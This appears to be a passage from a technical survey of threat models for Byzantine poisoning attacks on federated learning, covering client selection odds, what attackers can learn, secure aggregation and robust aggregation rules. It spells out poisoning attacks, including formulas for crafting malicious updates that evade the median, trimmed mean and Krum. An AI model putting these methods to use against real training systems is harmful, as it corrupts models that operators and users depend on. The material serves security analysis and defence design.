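For a rule that tolerates b malicious clients, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) gives the theoretical condition that no more than b malicious clients are selected in any of the T rounds. Otherwise the malicious clients can control the rule's output, and training is no longer guaranteed to converge. If only one client is selected per round, a single malicious selection gives the attacker full control. The paper therefore derives values of n and b that satisfy the condition with a chosen probability.

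Selecting more clients per round helps because the malicious share of a round then stays closer to f. In a large population with f = 20%, the chance that more than 30% of the selected clients are malicious is 12.1% for n = 10, 3.1% for n = 50 and 0.6% for n = 100. But over 1,000 rounds of training, even a 0.6% chance per round makes at least one such round 99.8% likely.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) applies the argument to majorities. A round can have a malicious majority even if most of the population is honest, and a rule that uses only that round's updates cannot reliably identify the honest side. The probability of avoiding such a round shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, T, so the probability of having at least one grows roughly in proportion to T at first and then levels off towards 100%. The paper describes this second probability as growing exponentially, which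 is imprecise. In the laboratory setting, a malicious majority occurs in 0.4% of rounds, so the probability of at least one in 200 rounds is 55%.

Small changes to the number of malicious clients a defence tolerates can greatly change the probability of a breach, so published probabilities are worth recomputing before relying on them. *FedVal* (2023) considers a system in which 10% of clients are malicious, the server selects 30 per round, and the defence holds as long as at most 40% of those selected are malicious. It concludes that a breach is very likely after 25,000 rounds. But a breach would require at least 13 malicious clients, which the binomial formula shows has a probability of 2.3 in a million per round, or only 5.6% over 25,000 rounds. The paper's description of its calculation instead counts nine or more malicious clients, or at least 30%, as a breach. With that limit, a breach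 would be 99% likely within about 2,300 rounds.

With f = 0.01% and n = 50, by contrast, the chance that the server selects at least two malicious clients in the same round is only 1.2% over 1,000 rounds. A rule that tolerates one malicious update per round would therefore almost always keep its guarantee for the whole training run. This setting tests whether an occasional single malicious update can do any harm, whereas the laboratory setting tests how a rule copes with many attackers at once.

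### How selection limits what the attacker sees

An attacker learns the current global model only when the server selects one of its clients, and some attacks require more than the current model. Cao and Gong describe a simple history attack that estimates the direction of honest training by subtracting the previous global model from the current one, then sends an update in the opposite direction. This attack requires the global models from two consecutive rounds.

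If a is the probability that a round includes at least one malicious client, the expected number of pairs of consecutive rounds that both include one is (T − 1)a² over T rounds. The table gives the results for 1,000 rounds.

| Setting | f | n | Rounds in which the attacker sees the model | Expected consecutive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large population, small rounds | 0.01% | 50 | 5 | 0.025 |
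| Large population, Gboard-sized rounds | 0.01% | 6,500 | 478 | 228 |
| 20 malicious clients among 100 | 20% | 10 | 905 | 818 |
| 100 fake clients beside 1,000 genuine ones | 9.1% | 50 | 992 | 984 |

In the first setting, the attacker would need about 40 complete training runs to expect a single pair. A threat model with f = 0.01% and n = 50 is therefore nearly incompatible with an attack based on consecutive models. With the 100 fake clients in the last row, the attacker misses fewer than 1% of rounds.

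Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to compromise an impractically large number of devices to see the model in most rounds. This is correct when rounds are small. With n = 50, the attacker needs 1.4% of all clients to see the model in half of the rounds, 140 times the proposed ceiling. With n = 6,500, it needs only 0.011%, barely above the ceiling.

If the server invites more clients than it needs, an attacker sees the model slightly more often, because a client receives the model even if its update arrives too late to count. With 30% extra invitations, the attacker in the first row would see the model in about 6.5 rounds instead of 5.

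The same arithmetic helps to explain why Cao and Gong disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues about how much selection protects against attacks. Cao and Gong reduced the share of clients selected per round from 100%, their default, to as low as 1% and found little effect on their attack. But even at 1%, the server selects about 11 of the 1,100 clients, one of which is fake on average, so about 65% of rounds contain a fake client. They also lengthened training in proportion, from 200 to 20,000 rounds for the image datasets, so the fake clients sent about 20,000 updates in total at either rate. Their result shows that a low selection rate is no defence when f is about 9%. It is consistent with most rounds having no attackers when fn is far below 1.

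### Which clients the percentage counts

Cao and Gong define the share of fake clients as the number of fake clients divided by the number of genuine ones. Their default of 100 fake clients beside 1,000 genuine ones is 10% by this definition, but the fake clients make up only 100 of 1,100, or 9.1%, of the population from which the server selects. If r is the ratio of fake to genuine clients, the share of all clients is:

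$$f = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

The difference between the ratio and the share is tiny for small values but grows quickly. Ratios of 1%, 25% and 100% correspond to shares of 0.99%, 20% and 50%.

Mozaffari and colleagues instead divide the number of fake clients by the total number of clients. In their FEMNIST experiments, an attacker with a 10% share has 378 fake clients alongside 3,400 genuine ones, which is 11.1% by Cao and Gong's definition. A 20% share requires 850 fake clients, or 25% by Cao and Gong's definition. At a reported 20%, the attacker in Mozaffari and colleagues' paper therefore has a quarter more fake clients per genuine client than the attacker in Cao and Gong's.

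Compromised clients are already part of the population, so only fake clients increase its size. If an attacker compromises c of N₀ original clients and adds k fake ones, the malicious fraction is f = (c + k)/(N₀ + k). One of Mozaffari and colleagues' hybrid attackers has 11 compromised and 366 fake clients alongside 3,389 honest ones, so f is 377/3,766, or 10%.

A percentage can also refer to the selected clients rather than the population. An experiment with exactly two malicious clients among the ten clients selected in every round has the same average as the laboratory setting above, but it leaves out the 9.5% of rounds without an attacker and the 11% in which Krum's condition fails. A threat model should specify whether m is fixed or random, and whether the attacker keeps the same clients throughout training.

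### When some clients have better odds than others

All of these calculations assume that every client has the same chance of selection. If a malicious client is instead r times as likely to be selected as an honest one, its effective share is:

$$f_{\text{eff}} = \frac{rf}{1-f+rf}$$

As long as the advantage stays constant, this value can replace f in the binomial formulas.

#### Availability and speed

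If honest phones are idle, charging and on an unmetered network a fifth of the time, an attacker that keeps its own phones ready all day makes them five times as likely to be selected. Its share of f = 0.01% then becomes an effective share of about 0.05%. With n = 50, the number of rounds with a malicious client rises from 5 to about 25 in 1,000. The advantage is largest at times of day when few honest phones are ready. Malware on ordinary people's phones has no such advantage unless it can make the phones falsely report that they are ready.

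Skipping training to respond sooner helps the attacker much less, because the server still has to invite the client first. If the server invites 30% more clients than it needs, the attacker's effective share can't exceed 1.3 times f.

#### Selection by loss

Some methods deliberately favour certain clients. Power-of-Choice, described in a survey by Gouissem and colleagues, favours clients whose data gives the model a high loss (a measure of its error), because the model has most to learn from them. In FedCS, the server asks a random group of clients about their computing power and network connection, then selects as many as can finish by a deadline. Clients supply much of this information themselves. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) therefore lists exaggerating capabilities as a way for a dishonest client to get selected. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client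 Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) also warns that malicious clients may change their behaviour or data to look more attractive.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* uses a selection scheme that malicious clients can exploit by reporting false losses. The server first picks more clients than it needs, asks each for its loss, and trains with those that report the highest values. In the laboratory setting, where 20% of the population is malicious, 40 candidates for 10 places would include an average of 8 malicious clients. If they all reported an enormous loss, they would take 8 of the 10 places. With f = 0.01% and 200 candidates for 50 places, false reports would raise the number of rounds with a malicious client from 5 to about 20 in 1,000.

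The same scheme also uses the average reported loss to judge whether an attack has ruined the model. Unless the server limits the values that clients can report, the loss that a malicious client reports to get selected could trigger a false alarm.

A more elaborate method, Oort, combines data and speed in one score. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, give it as:

$$U_i = |B_i|\sqrt{\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{j\in B_i} L_j^2}\times s_i$$

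Here B_i is the client's set of training examples, L_j is the loss on example j, and s_i is a speed factor, which is 1 for a client that finishes within the developer's time limit and smaller for a slower one. A client that finishes in time with 50 examples and a loss of 2 on each scores 100, but it can score 1,000 by reporting a loss of 20 on each. The server can time the response itself, but it has to rely on the client to report the loss. An attacker can also improve its clients' real speed or data quality, which Jiang and colleagues consider harder to detect than a false report.

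To guard against outliers, *Oort* (2020) caps each client's score, for example at the 95th percentile, drops clients after selecting them a certain number of times, and chooses at random among those with high scores. The cap prevents a client from outranking all others by claiming an absurdly high score, but a client that reports exactly the cap still ties with the top 5%. If the server chose at random from the top tenth of the population and every malicious client got into that group, the attacker's effective share would be ten times f. Dropping clients after repeated selection does little against an attacker with many fake clients, who can stay under the limit by using each one only a few times.

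#### Selection by past behaviour

A server could also favour clients that have sent good updates before. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that, under an earlier scheme of this kind, malicious clients can send well-trained updates until the server trusts them and then attack, and the server will keep selecting them. The paper proposes considering both a client's whole record and the last ten rounds for which the server selected it, so that neither an old reputation nor a short spell of good behaviour is enough.

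Such a record takes a long time to build in a large population. The expected number of selections per client is nT/N, which is 10 after 100 rounds in the laboratory setting. In the Japanese Gboard training, it was about 0.55 over all 3,000 rounds. An average phone would need almost 55,000 rounds, or nearly two years at the same pace, to reach ten selections. Until then, the server would have to choose almost at random, as the paper says it does in early rounds.

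#### Manipulation by the server and verifiable random selection

Threat models for untargeted attacks normally assume that the server selects clients honestly. Most research on attacks against client selection drops this assumption, but it focuses on privacy. For example, *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) considers a server that follows the training protocol but manipulates selection to learn one client's update despite secure aggregation. Jiang and colleagues argue that a malicious server is unlikely to damage the model because the server has spent computing power on training it.

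That argument does not cover an outsider who gains control of the server's machines. *DIST-FL* (2026) examines systems that combine updates inside a trusted execution environment. Whoever controls the surrounding machine can still exclude certain clients by withholding incoming updates or restoring the protected program to an earlier state. In the paper's example, the attacker leaves out the 25 of 75 clients that have pictures of trucks, and the resulting model recognises trucks poorly. The attacker needs no malicious clients, so a threat model based on f would not cover this attack.

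*Lotto* makes selection verifiable. Each client uses a secret key and the round number to compute a random value that it cannot choose but can prove it computed correctly. If the value falls below a threshold, the client becomes a candidate, and the other participants check its proof. The threshold admits about 30% more candidates than necessary, and the server picks the final n from them. Even if a malicious server discarded only honest candidates, the expected malicious share would rise to at most about 1.3 times f.

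Jiang and colleagues calculate the effect of *Lotto* for 200,000 clients, of which 1,000 are malicious (f = 0.5%), with 200 selected per round. An unrestricted malicious server could always fill more than 5% of the places with malicious clients. With *Lotto*, the probability that malicious clients fill more than 5% of the places is about 1.3 in ten million.

For selection by speed or loss, *Lotto* first excludes a fixed share d of the worst clients and then selects at random from the rest. Even if every malicious client remains, their effective share is at most f/(1 − d) before any discarding by the server. Excluding 75% of clients could raise a 5% share to 20%, but excluding 20% could raise it only to 6.25%. In tests with 700 clients, training with the 20% exclusion was about as fast as with Oort or slightly faster. The limit holds even when malicious clients exaggerate their loss or speed,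 so an honest server could use the same method to defend against them.

However, the method doesn't reduce f. *Lotto* relies on the cost of registering identities to limit the number of fake clients, and mentions a certificate that requires a personal ID, whereas Google's phones take part anonymously. It also selects from the clients that are eligible at the time, so phones that an attacker keeps plugged in all day would still enter the draw more often than others. The random value depends only on the client's key and the round number, so if round numbers are predictable, a malicious client could work out in advance which rounds it will be a candidate for. It could not change the result, but an attacker with many clients would know whether any of them could be selected near the end of training.

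## Listing what the attacker can and cannot learn

Some attacks need only the global model that the server sends to every selected client. Others assume the attacker also knows honest clients' updates or the server's aggregation rule. A threat model has to specify how the attacker gets each piece of information, as well as how it gets its clients. The table assumes a system in which phones compute their own updates.

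| Information | Who can obtain it | How | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current global model | Anyone who controls the software of a selected client | The server sends it | Only in rounds with a malicious client |
| Architecture and number of classes | The same | Reading the model | None after the first selection |
| Past global models | The same | Storing each model received | Gaps between selections |
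| Honest clients' updates | The server, unless it uses secure aggregation | Clients send them | Encryption keeps outsiders from reading them |
| Honest clients' data | The owner, and malware on the device | Reading the device | One break-in per client |
| Aggregation rule | The operator's staff, or anyone if the operator publishes it | Papers, public code, checks that run on the phone | Settings may stay secret |
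| Server's learning rate | The same | Published settings, or a rough estimate from successive models | Many attacks don't need it |
| Identities of selected clients | The server and network operators | Watching traffic | Anonymity networks hide addresses |

### Access to the model and to data

Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two levels of access to the global model. With whitebox access, the attacker knows the model's parameters and outputs in every round where the server selects a client the attacker controls. With nobox access, the attacker doesn't know the parameters, outputs or architecture. An attacker who uses model poisoning always has whitebox access, because they control the software that receives the model. An attacker who only corrupts the data on unmodified phones has nobox access.

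They also divide the attacker's knowledge of data into two levels. An attacker with full knowledge can read every client's data, and one with partial knowledge can read only the data on the clients it has compromised. They dismiss full knowledge as impractical in production. Fake clients fit neither level because they come with no honest user's data, so a threat model for them needs a third level, "none".

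Combining the type of poisoning, access to the model and timing (once before training or repeatedly during it) gives eight threat models, of which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two realistic. In the first, an attacker with nobox access poisons the data only once, because an attacker who can't see the model has nothing to adapt the data to. In the second, an attacker with whitebox access poisons the model throughout training. They reject data poisoning with whitebox access because an attacker who has broken into enough phones to follow the model would write updates directly.

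This argument works for the parameters, which change every round, but not for the architecture, which an attacker can learn from a single selection. Someone with one rooted phone and a thousand unmodified ones could read the architecture on the rooted phone and use it to design poisoned data for the rest. Shejwalkar and colleagues test their nobox attacker both with and without knowledge of the architecture, although their definition of that attacker excludes such knowledge. A threat model is clearer if it lists the parameters and the architecture separately.

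They also note that the model in training is not the one the phone uses for predictions, so an attacker learns nothing about the model in training by querying the app. That is true of its current parameters, but if it is an updated version of the old model, the attacker may well be able to learn its architecture and classes from the installed app.

### What encryption hides

On an encrypted and authenticated channel, the client and the server share keys that nobody else has. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading the messages, and authentication lets the recipient detect any that an outsider has altered or forged. Huang and colleagues assume such channels and conclude that the attacker doesn't know the benign updates.

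In *FedReview*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) assume the opposite, that the attacker can read clients' updates. They argue that this is possible if clients send the updates unencrypted or all encrypt them with the same key, and that giving every user a separate key could be difficult and costly. This argument is weak for phone apps, because HTTPS automatically sets up separate keys for each connection. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) describe encryption by HTTPS or similar means as typical for federated learning.

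Zheng and colleagues' defence provides a better reason. After collecting a round's updates, the server sends them to a second random group of clients, who rank them by how well they perform on their own data. If the attacker controls 20% of clients, their default assumption, some of these reviewers will usually be malicious and will receive honest clients' updates from the server itself. However, this happens only after the attacker has submitted its own updates for that round, so it can use the honest updates only in later rounds. An attack that requires honest updates from the current round is still unrealistic in this system.

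Encryption protects messages only in transit. Malware on a phone can read that phone's update before the app encrypts it, and a malicious client can send a false update over a secure channel. The channel lets the server verify which connection the update came from, but not whether the update is genuine.

### What traffic reveals

Encryption doesn't hide who communicates with the server, when, or how much data they exchange. An internet provider could therefore recognise participants by a large download from the training server followed by an upload of similar size. It can also block their messages without being able to read them.

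Severi and colleagues studied what an attacker in that position could do. They trained models with 60 or 100 clients, and the server selected 10 of them per round. The attacker wanted to lower accuracy on one class, which only 9 to 15 clients had in their data, so it first had to find those clients. After each round, it measured how much the new global model had improved on that class and credited the improvement to every client in that round. Clients with a high average over many rounds were likely to have data from the class.

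On a text-classification task, this method identified an average of 10 of the 15 relevant clients after 30 rounds and 11.75 after 70. If the attacker could read the individual updates, it found all 15 within 20 rounds. With encryption in place, blocking five clients from round 30 onwards reduced accuracy on the class from 53% to 6%. (The paper's introduction reports a different fall for five blocked clients, from 87% to 17%.) On a clothing-image task, an attacker who could observe only 20 of the 60 clients still caused a relative loss of about 44% on the class.

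This was a targeted attack, and the same experiments suggest that blocking traffic is a poor untargeted one, because the server still averages honest updates, only fewer of them. Blocking five random clients in the text task left accuracy on the target class at 54%, and the attack with encrypted traffic lowered overall accuracy by only about 1% on average.

The method also depends on a small population. Severi and colleagues calculate that an observer needs about 46 rounds to see each of 100 clients when 10 are selected per round. For the Japanese Gboard model, with 35.5 million phones and 6,500 selected per round, the same formula, N ln N / n, gives about 95,000 rounds, which would take more than three years at that model's training pace. The attacker also needs the global model in every round. Joining as a client does not guarantee selection, although Severi and colleagues justify this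 requirement by saying that anyone can join.

Blocking traffic could still help an untargeted attacker who also has malicious clients. If the attacker kept 90% of honest phones from reaching the server, each malicious client would be ten times as likely to be selected, raising the effective malicious share from 0.01% to about 0.1%. That would require control over the networks of nearly all users, which is conceivable only for an app used mainly in one country. The operator would also probably notice that so many phones had stopped reporting.

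### What two successive global models reveal

An attacker who receives the global model in two consecutive rounds can subtract one from the other. If η is the server's learning rate, then

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \eta \, A(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n)$$

where A is the aggregation rule. The difference is thus the aggregated update times the learning rate. Cao and Gong point out that an attacker who doesn't know η still learns the direction of the aggregated update, and can make up for the unknown length by scaling its own update generously.

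The difference does not reveal any single client's update. Suppose three clients hold equal amounts of data and send 4, 9 and 2 for some parameter, the server averages them, and η is 0.5. The average is 5, so the parameter changes by 2.5. An attacker who knows η can recover the 5, but updates of 5, 5 and 5 would have produced the same result. If the attacker controls the third client and knows that three took part, it can subtract its own 2 from the total of 15 to learn that the other two updates sum to 13, but it can't tell whether they are 4 and 9 or 6 and 7. With thousands of clients in a round, it learns practically nothing about any one of them.

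Several things can make even the aggregate less informative. If the attacker misses some rounds, the difference between the global models it receives is the sum of all the changes in between. If the server adds noise for differential privacy, the difference includes that noise, and if it uses an optimiser with momentum, the difference also includes parts of earlier updates. The attacker also always learns the aggregate one round late, but Cao and Gong argue that consecutive aggregated updates are similar, especially when training is nearly finished, so last round's direction is a reasonable guess for this round's.

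A threat model can assume that an attacker who is selected in enough rounds can estimate the average benign update. The attacker can't derive the spread of the benign updates from this estimate, and would need the spread to know how far a malicious update can deviate before it stands out.

### How secure aggregation works

With encrypted channels, the server can still read every update. Secure aggregation prevents this by having clients hide their updates behind random numbers, called masks, that cancel when the server adds everything up. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, describe a version designed for phones:

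1. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret number, exchanging the necessary public keys through the server. Both use it to generate the same mask, which has one entry for each model parameter.
2. Each client also chooses a private mask. It splits the secrets behind its masks into shares and distributes them among the other clients, so that a large enough group can reconstruct them together.
3. One client of each pair adds their common mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Both also add their private masks and send the result to the server.
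4. The server adds up what it has received. The common masks cancel, and the clients supply the shares the server needs to remove the private ones.

All arithmetic is modular, so numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. In this example, the limit is 100 and the updates are 4, 9 and 2, as before. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 30, clients 1 and 3 share 55, and clients 2 and 3 share 81.

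| Client | Update | Common masks | Private mask | Total | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +30 +55 | +17 | 106 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | −30 +81 | +41 | 101 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −55 −81 | +8 | −126 | 74 |

The server receives 6, 1 and 74, which sum to 81. It subtracts 66, the sum of the private masks, and gets 15, the sum of the updates. Because the masks are random, the server learns nothing about client 1's update of 4 from the 6 it receives.

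If client 1 drops out before sending anything, the server has only 1 and 74. Removing the private masks of clients 2 and 3 leaves 26, which is wrong because the masks they share with client 1 have not cancelled. The two remaining clients send the server their shares of client 1's key, and the server uses these to reconstruct the shared masks, 30 and 55. Adding them to 26 gives 111, which wraps around to 11, the correct sum of 9 and 2.

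The private mask protects a client that is merely late. If client 1's message arrives after the server has reconstructed the common masks, the server can subtract 85 from 6 and get 21, which is the update plus the private mask of 17. The server would need a second set of shares to remove that mask, but honest clients never release both sets for the same client.

The fraction of clients that must cooperate depends on how far they trust the server. Bonawitz and colleagues require more than half if the server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can, two thirds if it may lie about who dropped out, and four fifths if it can also read the memory of some phones. At the four-fifths threshold, malicious clients could stop a round by withholding their shares if they made up more than a fifth of its clients, but such a large fraction is practically impossible at f = 0.01%.

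The original protocol scales poorly to large rounds because every pair of clients needs a mask, and 6,500 clients form about 21 million pairs. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later version called SecAgg+ has each client share masks with only a few random neighbours, which reduces the server's total communication from the order of N² to N log N, where N is the number of clients in the round. *LightSecAgg* (So et al., 2021) redesigned the recovery step so that the server reconstructs one combined mask regardless of how many clients drop out. In tests with up to 200 clients, it was 8.5 to 12.7 times as fast as the original protocol.

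Secure aggregation barely changes what a malicious client can learn, because encryption already hides other clients' updates from it. An intruder who breaks into the server but only reads incoming data does learn less, because the updates are masked. In the original protocol, the server also sends all public keys to every participant, so a malicious client can learn how many others take part, but not who they are.

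### The conflict with robust aggregation

Secure aggregation was designed to protect privacy, and Bonawitz and colleagues assume in their analysis that all clients follow the protocol. If client 3 in the example enters 62 instead of 2, the server gets 75 instead of 15 and can't tell which client is responsible, or whether any of them did something wrong. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may have no validation data, so it may be unable to detect the damage by testing the model.

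Every rule except the average needs individual updates, so an operator who adopts basic secure aggregation can use only the average. Even norm bounding, which doesn't compare updates as the other robust rules do, needs each update's length.

The modular arithmetic limits what a malicious client can submit, but only very loosely. The protocol has to leave room for n updates of the maximum size so that the sum of honest updates doesn't wrap around. In the example, a modulus of 100 leaves room for three updates of up to 33 each, but a malicious client can submit any number up to 99. A malicious client's range is therefore about n times an honest client's, so the limit hardly restricts an attacker in a round of 6,500 clients.

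#### Proofs that an update is small enough

One solution is for each client to provide a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that its update is within a certain limit, which reveals nothing else about the update. *OPA* (2024) describes the usual statement to be proved as a limit on both the update's norm and its largest single entry.

*Armadillo* (2025) explains how ACORN, an earlier protocol, adds such checks to secure aggregation. Each client proves that its update satisfies both limits and that it masked this same update correctly. Without the second proof, a client could prove that a harmless update satisfies the limits and then send a different one. The clients and the server then check that the masks the server removes match the ones the clients committed to.

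*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) separates the direction of an update from its length. The client scales the update to a standard length and commits to each entry and to the original norm, fixing these values without revealing them. It can also prove that the scaled update has about the standard length, which prevents it from declaring a small norm while submitting a large vector. Each proof includes the training round number, so a client can't reuse an old one.

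These proofs let the server enforce a norm bound again, but it rejects oversized updates instead of shortening them, so honest clients have to clip their updates first. The server still can't use rules that compare updates, and a malicious client can still send an update of the maximum permitted length in the most harmful direction. The proofs also take computing time on the phone, and *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that practical systems keep the statements being proved simple for this reason.

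*SLVR* (2025) uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result from inputs that none of them can read. The parties calculate the norm of every update and accept only those whose norm is below a multiple of the median. They also test each updated model on other clients' validation data and compare its accuracy with that of the previous global model. This test can catch harmful updates that pass the norm check.

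#### Aggregation in trusted hardware

Another solution is to combine the updates inside a trusted execution environment, where a program can read each update but the server's operator can't. Daly and colleagues report that Meta's Papaya system aggregates updates from phones this way. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the design behind Google's current system, in which only approved programs in such hardware can decrypt what phones upload. In one counting task, the protected program clips each device's contribution, so a malicious client can't control the clipping. In principle, such a program could also compute a median or Multi-Krum.

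This removes the conflict between privacy and robust aggregation, but it doesn't show that any operator uses a robust rule. Eichner and colleagues want each user's privacy to hold even if all other users are fake, which is different from guaranteeing an accurate model in that case. The checks also mainly verify the server, not the phones. In Meta's system for collecting statistics, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), the phone verifies the code and settings of the server's hardware before sending anything. This confirms where the phone's data are going, but not whether the data are true. Intel's OpenFL is designed for trusted hardware on the clients too, so that the server can check which code produced an update before accepting it.

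Moving training itself into the server's hardware, as Google's current system for Gboard does, considerably changes what the attacker can learn. Eichner and colleagues point out that ordinary federated learning exposes every intermediate model to the devices, whereas a protected pipeline can release only the final result. Malicious clients then have nobox access and cannot compare successive models. However, the attacker can read the training program, because Google posts it in a public log so that outsiders can verify its privacy guarantees. Settings and model details that the operator loads while the program runs can remain private.

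The hardware can also leak information. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) identifies several ways an insider at the data centre could get around the protections for users' privacy on Google's platform by observing its behaviour from outside. An attacker who controls only phones cannot observe the platform this way.

### Whether the attacker knows the defence

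Published threat models differ on whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows it, even when the attacker only poisons data and never sees the model. Cao and Gong assume that the attacker doesn't know it, as do Huang and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues consider both an attacker who adapts to the defence and one who doesn't.

One reason to assume the attacker knows the aggregation rule is a principle in cryptography, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The rule is also hard to keep secret for years. Employees know it, companies publish papers about their systems, and an attacker who has to guess can start with the few well-known rules.

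Measures that protect users can also reveal the defence. If the phone clips its own update, anyone who reverse-engineers the app can find the clipping threshold. If clients must prove that their updates are below a fixed limit, every client must know that limit. If the operator publishes the training program so that users can verify it, the defence is public too. An attacker may also be able to test which rule the server uses by sending an extreme value for one parameter. That parameter would jump in the next model the attacker receives if the server uses plain averaging, but not if it uses the median.

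On the other hand, the rule normally runs on a server that clients can't inspect, and an outsider with a few fake clients may have no contact with anyone who knows it. An attack designed for one rule may also fail if the operator uses another or switches rules during training. An attack that works without knowing the rule threatens more systems, and the attacker can reuse it without studying each target.

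The right assumption depends on what researchers want to show. To show that a defence works, they should give the attacker the rule, because a defence that has stopped only uninformed attackers may fail once someone describes it publicly. Evidence that an attack is dangerous is stronger if the attacker doesn't know the rule, but a successful attack that uses the rule is still relevant to any system whose operator has published it.

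Knowing the aggregation rule helps an attacker more against some defences than others. With norm bounding at a fixed threshold τ, an attacker who knows τ can send the longest update that the server will leave unchanged, without knowing anything about the other clients. With the trimmed mean, the cut-off in each round depends on the values that honest clients send, so an attacker who knows the rule still has to estimate those values. A threat model should therefore list the rule, its settings and the honest clients' updates separately, since an attacker may know the first two but have no access to the third.

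## Attacks that need honest clients' updates or data

Against a robust aggregation rule, an attacker needs an update that does as much harm as the rule will let through, so it has to know roughly what honest clients are sending. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, an earlier paper by two of the researchers behind *Back to the Drawing Board*, write the malicious update as

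$$\Delta' = \bar{\Delta} + \gamma p$$

Here Δ̄ is the average of the benign updates that the attacker knows, p is a harmful direction, and γ determines how far the attacker moves in that direction. All m malicious clients send Δ′ or something very close to it. The attacker wants to move the aggregate as far as possible from Δ̄. Choosing the best p and γ together is hard because small changes to an update can abruptly change which updates a rule keeps. Attackers therefore usually fix the direction and search for the largest γ that the server will accept.

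### A Little Is Enough

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits the variation among honest clients' updates. A rule that looks for outliers can't single out a malicious update that stays within this variation, but a small shift in every parameter at once can still ruin the model. In a test without any defence, shifting every parameter of every client's model by one standard deviation reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.6% to 20.9%.

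For each parameter j, the attacker calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the benign values, and every malicious client sends

$$\Delta'_j = \mu_j + z\sigma_j$$

The attacker chooses z so that its own value becomes the median. For this it needs s honest clients with values even further out, who together with the malicious clients form a majority:

$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2}+1 \right\rfloor - m, \qquad \Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n}$$

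Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. The attacker uses the largest z that satisfies the condition.

Suppose the server selects 11 clients, 4 of them malicious. The seven honest clients send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 for one parameter, so the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.4. The attacker needs s = 6 − 4 = 2 honest clients to send values beyond its own. The limit for Φ(z) is 9/11, or 0.818, which gives z = 0.90. All four malicious clients send 1.0 + 0.90 × 0.4 = 1.36.

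| Rule | Calculation | Result | Distance from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (7.0 + 4 × 1.36) / 11 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Median | sixth of the eleven values | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| Trimmed mean, m = 4 | (1.2 + 1.36 + 1.36) / 3 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Krum | value closest to its five nearest neighbours | 1.36 | 0.36 |

Krum chooses a malicious value because the four identical ones are each other's nearest neighbours. The attack affects the plain average least, because the seven honest values dilute the four malicious ones. Baruch and colleagues also found averaging the least affected in their experiments. With 20% of workers malicious on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by 28% with averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These must be relative losses, because the model's accuracy was below 66% before the attack. An attacker who expects averaging would send a huge update instead,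 and Baruch and colleagues suggest assigning one malicious worker to do that.

The formula for z needs a correction. The s clients have to come from the n − m honest ones, so a reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *A Little Is Enough* (2019), writes the limit as (n − m − s)/(n − m). In the paper's own example, with 24 malicious clients out of 50, the original formula gives z = 1.75. Only about one of the 26 honest clients would lie beyond that value, but the attacker needs two. The reviewer's version gives about 1.4. In the earlier example, it would reduce the malicious value from 1.36 to 1.22.

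The main experiments used 51 workers, 12 of them malicious (24%), and all took part in every round. With these numbers, even the original formula gives a z of only about 0.6, but the tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used 1.5. The larger value makes more sense against Bulyan, whose first stage can leave 12 malicious updates among only 27. Anyone repeating the attack should therefore report the z they used as well as the formula.

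Researchers also disagree about what the attacker knows. Baruch and colleagues say the attacker needs only the data on its own workers, provided it controls a "representative portion" of the workers. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe the same attack as assuming complete knowledge of the benign updates. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that Baruch and colleagues didn't say which version of the attack they had tested, or what a representative portion was.

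### The Fang attack

In *A Little Is Enough*, the attacker adds zσ to every parameter, whichever way training is moving it. This pushes some parameters backwards and others too far forwards. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, always push backwards. They define s as a list with one entry for each parameter, +1 if the parameter would increase without an attack and −1 if it would decrease. The attacker then maximises

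$$s^{\top}(w - w')$$

where w is the next global model without the attack and w′ is the model with it.

How the attacker does this depends on the aggregation rule. Against Krum, one malicious client sends the update −λs, and the other malicious clients send nearly identical updates so that Krum is more likely to select it. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until a local run of Krum selects the malicious update. To run this test, the attacker must know the honest clients' updates as well as the aggregation rule.

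Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker needs only the sign s and the smallest and largest honest values of each parameter. If the parameter would increase, all malicious clients send values below the smallest honest one. In the example with 11 clients, any four values below 0.4 pull both the median and the trimmed mean down by 0.4 to 0.6, a slightly larger shift than with *A Little Is Enough*. Sending −1,000 would have the same effect, but Fang and colleagues keep the values close to 0.4 so that they don't stand out.

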